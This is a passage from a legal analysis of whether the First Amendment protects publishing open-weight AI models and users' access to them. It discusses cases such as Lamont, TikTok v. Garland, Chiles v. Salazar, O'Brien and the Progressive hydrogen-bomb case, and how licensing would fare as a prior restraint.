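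**Supplying a product.** Most well-known releases look more like distribution. The industry letter posted by Microsoft (2026) describes open-weight models as ones that people can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". According to the letter, these models make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable, and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. These are good policy arguments, but they describe something that people use. A government lawyer could quote them to show that the publisher was handing over a tool, which is how the dissenting judge in Bernstein's case saw encryption software.

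A company can improve its position by publishing research along with the model. The letter also includes the word "inspect," and researchers study commercial releases. The company's profit motive probably wouldn't lead a court to ignore this use, since newspapers and film studios also seek profit. But the company would need evidence that researchers learn from the weights, and Defense Distributed failed to supply that kind of detail about its gun files. A company that could show only that millions of people run its model would have to rely on those users' rights.

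**Protesting.** A developer might also publish weights to defy a law against publishing them. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply to that release. In the 1990s, opponents of the encryption rules mocked them by printing a short encryption program on T-shirts. Alec Muffett, a security engineer, predicted in a reply to Rozenshtein that somebody would print model weights on T-shirts by 2026.

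The protester's message must be clear from the act itself. In 2006 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by law schools that kept military recruiters off campus to protest against the ban on openly gay soldiers. The Court held that the conduct was not expressive enough, because people who saw recruiters interviewing elsewhere would not have known why unless the schools explained it. A developer who quietly uploads a model has the same problem, but one who uploads it on the day a ban takes effect, after months of public argument, is closer to the student with the flag, whose neighbours knew what had just happened at Kent State.

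Even then, protection would not go very far. In *O'Brien*, a man who burned his draft card in protest lost because the government had a reason to protect draft cards that had nothing to do with his opinion. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare AI safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry summer, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. A developer can also protest AI safety rules by publishing an essay or a harmless model. The government would have little reason to stop someone from wearing a T-shirt printed with weights in protest, because a T-shirt has room for perhaps a few thousand weights, far too few to run a dangerous model.

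## Do users have a right to obtain and run open models?

Americans probably have some First Amendment right to use AI models for reading, writing and research, and a ban on publishing weights would burden that right even if weights are not speech. A ban on printing presses would violate the First Amendment although a press expresses nothing by itself, and users could argue that a ban on weights also takes away a means of producing and receiving speech. But no court has recognised a right to obtain model weights, and the government could probably defeat a user's claim more easily than a publisher's claim that publishing weights is speech.

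Users could not demand the weights of a model that its developer wants to keep closed. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Supreme Court said that freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker. Users could challenge only a government rule that stops a willing developer from publishing them, but they could sue without the developer. Consumers rather than pharmacists brought the Virginia case, and they overturned a ban on advertising drug prices.

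### Are a model's answers speech?

Users have the simplest claim if a model's answers are speech that users have a right to receive. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) describes a disagreement about this: some scholars would protect outputs at least through users' rights to receive information and create their own speech, and others would not.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue for First Amendment protection for AI output. They accept that an AI program has no rights and no self to express. The company that trains it may be a speaker, as an editor is, because of the choices it makes in training, but they concede that this is a hard question when nobody at the company foresaw a particular answer. They think courts may not need to decide it, because readers have rights of their own. Americans have a protected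 interest in reading Aristotle, even though courts say that the dead have no constitutional rights. Similarly, a state law against AI answers about abortion or climate change would keep voters from arguments they might find persuasive, even if no person wrote them.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that protected speech needs a speaker with constitutional rights and that a chatbot's answer has none. The answer isn't the developer's speech, because the developer builds the system to discuss almost anything, including opinions the developer rejects. It isn't the user's speech either, because the user asks a question to get something new. The model has no rights, and a company cannot claim a speech right that none of the people in it has.

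Salib accepts that model outputs are much like speech, and compares them to the words of a foreigner abroad. The First Amendment does not protect the foreigner, but it gives Americans some protection as listeners. So he and Volokh agree that users have rights, and disagree mainly about how strong those rights are.

Salib's main evidence that listeners' First Amendment rights are weak is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused him a visa. The Supreme Court accepted that the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate and genuine reason. Salib would apply the same lenient standard to limits on AI outputs.

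The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reads *Kleindienst* as a case about immigration, where courts give the government unusual freedom. Salib replies that in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), also an immigration case, the Court protected a union organiser from deportation because he was already in the country and had speech rights. The reply is not conclusive, since courts have long given the government more freedom to refuse entry than to deport. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California stop journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face. But courts defer to prison officials too, so neither *Kleindienst* nor *Pell* is good evidence of how they would treat a limit on what an ordinary adult can read at home.

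Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, go further than Salib, arguing that speech requires a human who intends to convey something. A walker who finds a profound message in the shape of a rock has no First Amendment right to stop the city from removing the rock. If a model's output is like the rock, there is no speech for the user to receive. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes the same point with a falling tree, although it calls listeners' rights perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting outputs.

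The comparison with a rock is unpersuasive because a model's answer, unlike a rock, can contain an argument. A voter who asks a model for the best case against a new tax can check each reason and accept or reject it, just as with a pamphlet. A government that banned such answers would control what voters can learn about its own tax. The ban would still harm the voter, even though the answers may involve no author's rights because they have no author.

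Atkinson and his co-authors are right, however, that a thing is not speech merely because people learn from it, since people also learn from smoke alarms. Even they think the First Amendment protects what a person does with an output, such as publishing it. If a limit on outputs would predictably affect that later speech, they would apply a weak form of intermediate scrutiny.

### The Garcia ruling

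Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, was one of the first judges to consider whether chatbot output is speech. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, killed himself. The company argued that listeners may receive speech "regardless of its source", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*. Garcia answered that listeners' rights derive from a human speaker, and that nobody in the case claimed to be one (Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*).

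In May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead. WUFT (2025), a Florida broadcaster, reported that she found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech" and that the company could assert this right for them. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company still had to show that there was speech for users to receive. The company had compared chatbots to video games and other media that the First Amendment protects. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, Conway wrote that the question was how chatbots were similar to these media, rather than whether they were.

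Conway also wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The law professor Eric Goldman replied in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that speech is words strung together, and that the only reasonable question for the judge was who the speaker was. He was also uncomfortable relying on a listener's right when the listener was allegedly the person harmed. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also criticised the ruling in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025).

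*Garcia* is weak evidence for either side in a dispute about weights. Conway ruled at an early stage, when she had to assume the mother's allegations were true, and her decision does not bind other judges. The parties later settled. The case also concerned compensation for harm to a child, while a ban on open weights would limit what adults may use.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive answer. In one pending case, a widow who says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI is closer to a dispute about weights because it challenges a ban on a tool. Minnesota prohibited "nudification" technology,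 which can make a photograph of a clothed person look like a nude. The technology blog Techdirt condemned such apps but called the law far too broad.

### Chinese models and American readers

A developer in China could not bring a First Amendment challenge to a US ban. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Congress had required groups that received US money to fight HIV/AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court ruled in 2013 that this condition violated the rights of American groups, but in 2020 it refused to extend that protection to their legally separate foreign affiliates. DeepSeek therefore has no First Amendment right to publish from Hangzhou, although a Chinese researcher working in California has free-speech rights. American users,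 or American companies that host DeepSeek's models, would have to bring the claim.

The best precedent for users is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office hold foreign mail that it considered communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, without having to ask. The Court struck down the law because it burdened his rights as the reader, regardless of whether the Chinese sender had any.

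Salib reads *Lamont* narrowly, as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. The Court's worry that people would be afraid to return the card gives this reading some support. But that fear would not have mattered if they had no right to the magazine. An outright ban would also have burdened Lamont more than the card did.

*Lamont* is harder to apply to weights than to magazines. Lamont could read *Peking Review* as soon as it arrived, while a person who downloads a DeepSeek model receives numbers and must run them to get answers. The government could argue that it was blocking the import of a machine rather than ideas. A court's response would probably depend on the government's reason for the ban. DeepSeek's chatbot has refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and has repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. If Congress banned the model to protect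 Americans from such propaganda, its aim would be much the same as that of the foreign mail law. If Congress acted because the model helps people break into computers, users would have a much weaker argument under *Lamont*.

American hosts could also rely on *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold applies to AI companies. Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without having to prove that he knew its contents. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because booksellers who faced that risk would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A cloud company could make the same argument against a vague ban with heavy penalties. The argument would be weaker if the government published a clear list of forbidden models.

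### Ink, cameras and other tools for speaking

People also use models to draft, edit and research their own work. The Supreme Court has protected the materials of speech before, most clearly in *Minneapolis Star* (1983). Minnesota taxed the ink and paper that publications used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large newspapers paid, and the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court struck down the tax even though it found no sign that the state wanted to punish the paper. It worried that a government that can tax the press separately can also threaten it. A general sales tax that included ink would have been lawful.

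Volokh and his co-authors think AI programs deserve the same protection as cameras. Several federal appeals courts have held that people may film police officers in public, because a recording helps them speak about what they saw. This protection applies even though the camera is not a speaker and the person filming may not have said anything yet. Salib agrees that models are useful for proofreading and brainstorming, but he would apply only intermediate scrutiny.

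Atkinson and his co-authors object that nobody has a right to the best available tool. They argue that a laptop is a better writing tool than a stone and chisel, but that this does not create a right to a laptop. Similarly, a sculptor might get striking results by firing a machine gun at marble, but has no free-speech right to the gun. They are right that one sculptor's use does not make a ban on machine guns a speech restriction, but a language model is different because its main use is producing language. They also list the printing press among technologies without First Amendment protection, even though the amendment names the press.

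A ban on weights would still differ from the ink tax, because Minnesota singled out publications, while a ban on a general-purpose model would also affect people who use it for accounting, chemistry or hacking. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), where the company and some of its American users challenged a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the burden on their expression called for First Amendment review, and then upheld the law. So even if users of open models persuaded a court to review a ban under the First Amendment, the court could still uphold it.

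### Are closed models a good enough substitute?

Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, but argues that most of them don't need the weights because they use closed models or access a model through the cloud. This is true of most users, but some cloud services run open models that other companies developed, and they could not offer those models if the developers had never released the weights.

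The Supreme Court considered a similar reply in *Kleindienst*. The government argued that the professors could read Mandel's books or hear him by telephone. The Court answered that face-to-face debate may have qualities of its own, and declined to hold that the alternatives extinguished the professors' interest. But it said alternatives might matter if a court had to weigh that interest against the government's. A court could likewise hold that ChatGPT's availability does not defeat the users' claim at the outset, but count it heavily against them when weighing the interests if ChatGPT met most of their needs.

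Access to a model hosted by a company would not meet every user's needs. A reporter with leaked documents may not want to send them to a company's server, where somebody else could obtain them. In May 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. A model on the reporter's own computer avoids that risk.

Barthold relies on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films in his own home. He admits that the decision rests partly on privacy in the home. The Court also limited *Stanley* in 1973, when it let the government stop a traveller from importing obscene films for his private use. *Stanley* is therefore more helpful to someone who already has a model on a laptop than to someone who still wants to download one.

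Open weights also let people keep a model and change it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost the model immediately, but a downloaded copy would have kept working. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship, and published the new weights. Some closed developers sell retraining, but they decide what customers may do with it. Researchers usually cannot study a closed model's internal steps, for example to find out why its political answers are slanted.

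The most difficult difference between closed and open models concerns refusals. A closed model may refuse to help a novelist write a convincing poisoner or a historian translate terrorist propaganda. The refusal does not violate the First Amendment, because the company is private. But if the government banned open models, a few companies would decide what people could ask the best models, and officials who wanted to influence those decisions would need to pressure only those companies. The government would reply that freedom from refusals is dangerous, because a copy that answers a novelist's questions about poison will also answer a poisoner's, and nobody can check who is asking.

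Users also have a weaker claim if a ban covers only the most capable models. A smaller open model could probably summarise the reporter's leaked documents and help the novelist write the poisoner. Someone who wants a powerful model to manage invoices or operate a computer may have no speech claim. The best plaintiff would be someone with a specific reading, writing or research task that neither a closed service nor a smaller open model can do.

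## Which constitutional test would a court apply to a restriction?

If a court accepts that the First Amendment gives the publication of weights some protection, its choice of test would depend mainly on what triggers the restriction. It would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule based on the amount of computing power used in training, and strict scrutiny to a rule based on the opinions in a model's output. A rule based on dangerous abilities is harder to classify, because some abilities are dangerous only through the information people get from the model.

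Three drafts of the same ban show how the choice works. Each begins "No one may publish the weights of a model that ..."

| Draft | How the sentence ends | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Compute draft | used more than 10^26 operations in training | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Weapons draft | gives people without expert training substantial help in making a biological weapon | Disputed |
| Opinion draft | promotes the views of a hostile foreign government | Strict scrutiny |

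### The four parts of the O'Brien test

Judges in the code cases mostly used the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) or a close relative of it. The Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card because the law against destroying the cards met four conditions:

1. The government had the constitutional power to make the rule. Congress can raise armies, so it can run a draft and issue cards.
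2. The rule furthered an important interest. The cards proved that men had registered and helped draft boards reach them quickly.
3. That interest had nothing to do with suppressing expression. A missing card caused the same trouble whether its owner burned it in protest or shredded it in private.
4. The rule limited expression no more than was essential to that interest.

The fourth condition sounds stricter than it is, because in later cases the Court has asked only whether a rule burdens substantially more speech than necessary.

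The third condition determines whether *O'Brien* applies at all. If the government's interest concerns what somebody communicates, a court uses a more demanding test instead. O'Brien himself argued that Congress had really wanted to silence protesters, and some members had said things that supported him, but the Court refused to treat their motives as grounds for striking down the law. A senator's stray remark about a model's politics would therefore probably not change the test for the compute draft.

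### When does a rule depend on content?

The modern rule comes from *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). The town of Gilbert, Arizona, set different limits for different kinds of outdoor signs. A small church without its own building put up signs to tell people where it would hold Sunday services. The town allowed these signs no earlier than 12 hours before a service but let political signs stay up for months. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the limits, although nobody had shown that the town disliked the church's message.

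Under *Reed*, a rule is content-based if its wording singles out speech by topic or message. The Court added that defining speech by its "function or purpose" can also make a rule content-based. A rule with neutral wording is still content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message.

The phrase "function or purpose" could have endangered nearly every rule about software, but the Court narrowed it in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin let businesses put digital signs on their own premises but banned new digital billboards that advertised things elsewhere. A lower court had called this distinction content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which rule applied. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the official read the sign only to find out where the advertised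 thing was. After that decision, a rule based on function is content-based only if the function is a stand-in for subject matter.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court noted that TikTok could not avoid the law by changing what appeared on its app, which suggested that the law was neutral. A developer likewise could not avoid the compute limit by changing what a model says, but could avoid the opinion draft by retraining the model to express other views. The result is less clear for the weapons draft, because a developer might comply by removing certain biology papers from the training data so that the model had less to say about the subject.

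The compute draft therefore looks content-neutral. Paradis would still apply strict scrutiny to laws about the size of language models, because he considers the weights pure speech. He compares such laws to rules about the resolution of an image or the tone of a piece of music. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court applied a form of intermediate scrutiny when it upheld New York's control of the volume at a Central Park concert stage. Although music is fully protected speech, the Court used this less demanding test because the city's control of the volume did not depend on what the bands played. Even if Paradis is right that weights are pure speech, a limit that does not depend on their content should face the same test.

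The government's reasons for the compute limit could complicate this. If Congress set the limit because large models can break into computers by themselves, it could defend the limit without mentioning the content of their output. If its only reason was that large models give good advice about growing anthrax, a challenger could argue that the justification depends on content, which would raise the same dispute as the weapons draft.

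A restriction based on compute would probably face an easier constitutional test than one based on capability, but it would be a worse rule because compute is a weaker indicator of danger.

### Can the government call publication conduct?

Government lawyers would probably describe a ban on publishing weights as a rule about supplying a dangerous tool. They tried a similar argument at the Supreme Court in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law forbids giving foreign terrorist organisations "material support", which includes training and expert advice. The Humanitarian Law Project, a human-rights group, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the government had listed as one of these organisations, to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations.

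The government argued that the law was aimed at the conduct of helping terrorists, so *O'Brien* should apply. The Court disagreed because whether the group broke the law depended on what it said. The law made it a crime to teach a "specific skill" but not to pass on general knowledge.

The government still won, by six votes to three. Cole (2013), who had represented the group, found this surprising because the government had not argued that the law could pass anything stricter than intermediate scrutiny. The majority relied heavily on the judgment of Congress and the State Department that any help frees a terrorist group's resources for violence. It also stressed that the law covered only speech addressed to these groups or coordinated with them, which left people free to speak independently on any subject. A developer who publishes weights for everyone is not working with a terrorist group,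 so a ban on publication would reach much further than the law in *Holder*.

The Supreme Court returned to the distinction between speech and conduct in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of anyone under 18, a practice known as "conversion therapy". Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to those conversations. The lower courts treated her talk as medical treatment and required only a rational basis for the law. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1, reasoning that calling speech a treatment does not turn it into conduct.

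A lighter test can apply if the speech is integral to a separate crime, or if the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to what the conduct expresses, as a ban on outdoor fires does when it stops someone from burning a flag. Under *Chiles*, the government cannot get a lighter test just by showing that a law mostly regulates conduct.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, reads *Chiles* as the end of the "labeling game" in disputes about online speech, which is too optimistic for publishers of weights. A developer must first establish that there is speech to protect, which nobody could seriously doubt in *Chiles* because Chiles spoke aloud to her clients. Once a developer has established that, the government can't get a more lenient test just by calling weights a tool.

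*Chiles* also weakens an argument that Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein made in Lawfare in 2024. They thought that even if weights were speech, dangerous capabilities would almost certainly count as speech integral to crime or speech that helps terrorists. *Chiles* describes speech integral to crime as speech with a close causal connection to separately unlawful conduct. Releasing a model to millions of people, nearly all of whom use it for ordinary work, has no such connection to any particular attack.

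The opinion draft is the easiest for a challenger to defeat. It restricts models for expressing one side's views, and the Supreme Court repeated in *Chiles* that governments must nearly always avoid such rules. The Court has applied this principle even to "fighting words", a kind of insult that the First Amendment normally does not protect. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), it struck down a city's ban on hateful symbols because the ban would have punished only one side's insults in a dispute. A developer could cite *R.A.V.* even if a court thought weights deserved little protection.

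### Content-based rules with a lighter test

Courts do not always apply strict scrutiny to a rule that depends on content. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The law depends on content, but six justices applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. They reasoned that a state may require proof of age because minors have no right to this material, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny.

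The government might defend the weapons draft in the same way, by arguing that nobody has a right to get help with a biological weapon and that the burden on other uses of the model is incidental. But Texas relied on an old category of unprotected speech, material that is obscene for minors. The Court has never recognised a similar category for dangerous technical knowledge, and it is very reluctant to create new ones. Adults in Texas can also still see the websites after proving their age, while nobody could download a model that the weapons draft covered.

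Justice Kagan's separate opinion in *Chiles* would probably help the government more. She agreed that Colorado had favored one viewpoint, but wrote that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would be a harder case. The Court has sometimes applied a lighter test to such laws when there was no realistic danger that officials were suppressing ideas. She cited a 2024 case in which the Court let the government refuse to register the trademark "Trump too small" because it used a living person's name without consent.

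The weapons draft might qualify for the lighter test, because a method for growing a pathogen is not an opinion that officials are likely to want to silence. But only Justice Sotomayor joined Kagan's opinion, which was mainly about doctors and counsellors.

### What TikTok's loss means for AI models

*TikTok* is the government's best recent precedent on national security. All nine justices voted to uphold the law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Courts are usually suspicious of a law that names one company, but the Supreme Court accepted the government's reason for treating TikTok differently, which was that China could force the owner to hand over personal data about 170 million American users. Because this concern was unrelated to the videos' content, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny.

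TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, because it had better ways to spy. The Court answered that judges owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions. The government had shown that China had spent years collecting data about Americans, and the Court found it reasonable to infer that China might use TikTok for the same purpose, even if it had not yet done so. A government that fears a future attack with an AI model would quote this part of the opinion.

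The privacy argument would not apply to downloaded weights, because people can run them without sending the developer any data. The government would need another reason to ban a Chinese model's weights, such as hidden flaws in the code the model writes or the model's usefulness to hackers.

The government also wanted to stop China from secretly changing what TikTok's users saw. TikTok called this a content-based reason that tainted the whole law. The Court did not decide which test applies when a law has both content-based and content-neutral reasons, because it found that Congress would have passed this law for data protection alone. Justice Gorsuch was glad that the Court had not endorsed the government's second reason, and wrote that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". If Congress banned Chinese models because of both cyberattacks and propaganda,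 a court might have to decide which test applies to a law with mixed reasons.

The decision is also deliberately narrow. The Court ruled a week after hearing argument and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, had "serious reservations" about whether the law was content-neutral.

### Two readings of the weapons draft

On one reading, the weapons draft regulates what a model does. The Lawfare article takes this view of capability rules. Uploading a file does not tell anyone how to make a weapon, because somebody else has to run the model, ask for help and act on the answer. The government would have the same reason for the ban if the model designed a toxin and sent the design to a laboratory machine without anyone reading it. Judge Newman reasoned similarly about the DVD program in *Corley*, as did the D.C. Circuit in *Green*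 in 2022, several years after *Reed*. This reading leads to intermediate scrutiny.

On the other reading, the draft regulates the content of a model's output. The Lawfare article gives an example of a safety test in which experts prompt a model to design a new biological weapon, and the model fails if it does. Examiners would often have to read the model's answers to decide whether its developer could publish the weights. After *City of Austin*, the need to read something doesn't by itself make a rule content-based. But these examiners would be reading the answers for their substance, to find out whether someone could learn from them how to make a weapon.

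This resembles the distinction in *Holder* between a specific skill and general knowledge. In *TikTok*, decided after *City of Austin*, the Supreme Court still cited the law in *Holder* as an example of regulating speech by its function or purpose. If Congress banned a printed manual with the same instructions, a court would probably call the ban content-based.

The government could answer that courts have applied the easier test even to printed instructions. Paradis writes that appeals courts have used *O'Brien* for instructions on tax evasion, making illegal drugs and murder for hire. But that approach is hard to reconcile with *Holder*, in which the government lost the same argument about training and advice, and *Chiles* has made it harder still.

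The better reading probably depends on the model. If a chatbot explains laboratory steps in prose, the danger comes from a person reading and understanding them, and the draft looks content-based. If a program produces genetic sequences, or an AI agent orders supplies and runs the equipment, the danger comes more from what the software does. Congress could strengthen its position by basing the trigger on results, such as how often beginners complete a laboratory task with the model's help, rather than on a list of forbidden answers. But a court that followed *Chiles* would look past the wording to what the rule restricts.

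The choice of test could also depend on whose rights the court is protecting. If a laboratory publishes weights so that other researchers can study how the model works, the government's reasons for restricting them would be unrelated to what those researchers learn, which suggests intermediate scrutiny. Users, by contrast, claim a right to the model's answers, and the government would be banning the model because of the information in some of those answers. Users may therefore have the better argument for strict scrutiny, even though their right to obtain weights is harder to establish.

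A lower court that followed the code cases would probably choose intermediate scrutiny. *Holder* and *Chiles* give a challenger a serious argument against that choice, particularly if the model mainly produces text.

### Applying intermediate scrutiny to the weapons draft

If a court did choose intermediate scrutiny, the weapons draft would probably survive, provided that the government had specific evidence.

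Congress would have little difficulty establishing its power to make the rule, because it can regulate commerce across state and national borders, and a file on the internet crosses both. An agency acting alone would need authority from a statute. In 2020, courts blocked President Trump's first restrictions on TikTok because the restrictions exceeded his powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

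Preventing a biological attack is clearly an important interest, but the government would have more trouble proving that the models it wants to ban add to the danger. The most useful evidence would be a controlled trial in which one group of beginners used the model and another used only search engines and models already available. The government would also need to show that attackers lack the knowledge a model provides, because a better explanation may not help them much if they are held back mainly by a shortage of equipment or practical skill. It would also need tests showing that people can remove the model's refusals after downloading it.

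Under *TikTok*, the government would not have to wait for an attack before restricting a model. But the Supreme Court still asked for substantial evidence, unlike Judge Richey in *Karn*, who refused to examine the government's claim of danger. The Court also deferred to Congress, which had acted after years of official investigation and failed negotiations with the company. An official who restricted a model by letter, without published findings, would have a weaker claim to that deference.

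Secrecy would be a particular problem for biological risks. The Court decided *TikTok* without relying on the government's classified evidence. Gorsuch thought that secret evidence raised obvious constitutional concerns, though he suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules might find a fair way to use it. A detailed report on how a model helps someone make a pathogen could help an attacker, so the government might have to publish the success rates from its trials without the methods.

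The two readings differ on whether a restriction meets the third condition, that the government's interest is unrelated to suppressing expression. A court that had accepted the functional reading would already have decided this condition in the government's favor.

The government would find it hardest to show that the rule fits the danger. In *TikTok*, the Court emphasised that the ban was conditional, because the app could continue operating if its owner sold it. The weapons draft is also conditional if developers can remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest of the model. If they can't do so without ruining the model, the draft would also block its harmless uses, which is a much heavier burden on speech. The government would therefore want evidence that developers can remove the ability and keep the model useful, for example by filtering the training data.

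The government should also be able to explain why milder measures would not work. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), Massachusetts kept most people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics. The Supreme Court treated the law as content-neutral but still struck it down, because the state had not seriously tried less restrictive measures that other places used. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein accept in Lawfare that a state might also lose because of how it enforced a restriction, if it rejected every developer's safety certificate unread or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

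A challenger would probably argue that similar models were already online. TikTok made a similar argument about other apps that collect data, and the Court replied that the government need not solve a whole problem at once. But a rule must still serve the government's goal better than having no rule would. If anyone could already download an equally capable Chinese model, banning an American one would do little to stop an attacker. The government would need to show that the banned model would help attackers clearly more than the models already available, and it would have to repeat that comparison as new models appeared.

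## Is a licence to publish weights an unlawful prior restraint?

If publishing weights is speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, which courts presume is invalid even when the rule has a good purpose. Courts have allowed some licensing systems that limit officials' discretion and bring disputes before a judge quickly, but export licensing does neither well.

### Why courts prefer punishment afterwards

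In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court described English press licensing as the main abuse that the free-speech guarantee was meant to prevent. England's Printing Act of 1662 made it an offence to publish a book without an official's approval, even if the book was harmless.

There are practical reasons too. Suppose a magazine wants to print instructions for picking locks. If the law only punishes harmful publications, the magazine can publish, and a prosecutor must then persuade a jury that an article everyone has been able to read was harmful. If the magazine needs a licence, an official can stop the article just by not acting on the application. The official will also be blamed for approving something dangerous but rarely for refusing something harmless, because the public never sees what was refused.

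Courts' preference for punishing speech after publication, rather than blocking it beforehand, makes less sense for model weights, because a fine doesn't retrieve the file. A small developer whose model helped somebody make a pathogen could never pay for the harm. But a newspaper that prints a military secret can't take it back either, and courts developed the rule against prior restraints partly in cases about secrets. To justify a licence, a government would need to show more than that publication is permanent.

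### Near, the Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

The modern rule against prior restraints dates from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's Minneapolis newspaper had accused the police chief and other officials of protecting gangsters. A state court closed it under a law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, reasoning that officials who thought the accusations were false could sue for libel. But it accepted that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

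In the troopship example, the enemy reads the sailing date and sinks the ship. Publishing a chatbot's weights is less directly connected to an attack, because other people would have to act on the chatbot's answers first. Publishing the weights of a model that can break into computers by itself would be closer to the troopship example.

In June 1971, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused because the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint. All nine justices wrote separately, so the case has no agreed test. Lawyers usually quote Justice Stewart, who asked whether disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher present this as the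 Court's standard, but only Justice White joined Stewart's opinion. Justice Brennan, quoted in Princeton's *The Pentagon Papers Case*, rejected any restraint based on "surmise or conjecture".

The Pentagon Papers were a history of past decisions, so the government had trouble explaining how printing them would cause a particular disaster. With an AI model, the government could run tests and describe what the model can do. But it would still be predicting what strangers will do with the model, and under Stewart's test a likely harm is not enough. Mark and Scher, who favour licensing, concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative risk, even a risk of human extinction.

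The government did once win an order blocking publication of technical material, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. Judge Warren, of the federal trial court in Wisconsin, issued a temporary restraining order on March 9, 1979 and a longer-lasting preliminary injunction later that month. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a bomb takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. A mistake in the magazine's favour, he wrote, "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

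In June, the U.S. District Court held a closed hearing on the magazine's request to lift the injunction, and Warren kept it in place. Other newspapers then published the same information. The government gave up, and the article appeared that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right.

*Progressive* is the closest of these cases to a dispute about weights, and it partly supports the government. Warren blocked publication of technical information because it might speed up a weapons programme, even though readers would have needed much more than the article to build a weapon. But he relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons data and lets the government ask a court to stop its release. Congress has passed no similar law for model weights.

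The case also shows how hard it is to keep an idea secret once several people can work it out. An injunction might work better for weights in this respect, because nobody can reconstruct a particular file of a trillion weights by reasoning, the way an amateur can rediscover the principle of a bomb. But the injunction would be pointless if the file had already leaked or if another developer released an equally capable model soon afterwards.

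### Orders against one publisher and licences for everyone

In all three cases, the government went to court against a particular publisher. It could likewise ask a judge to stop a named developer from publishing a named model's weights. The judge would see evidence about that model before ruling, and the government would have to meet something like the Pentagon Papers standard.

A licensing law would make every developer above some threshold wait for permission to publish weights, including developers whose models are harmless. An agency rather than a judge would make the first decision.

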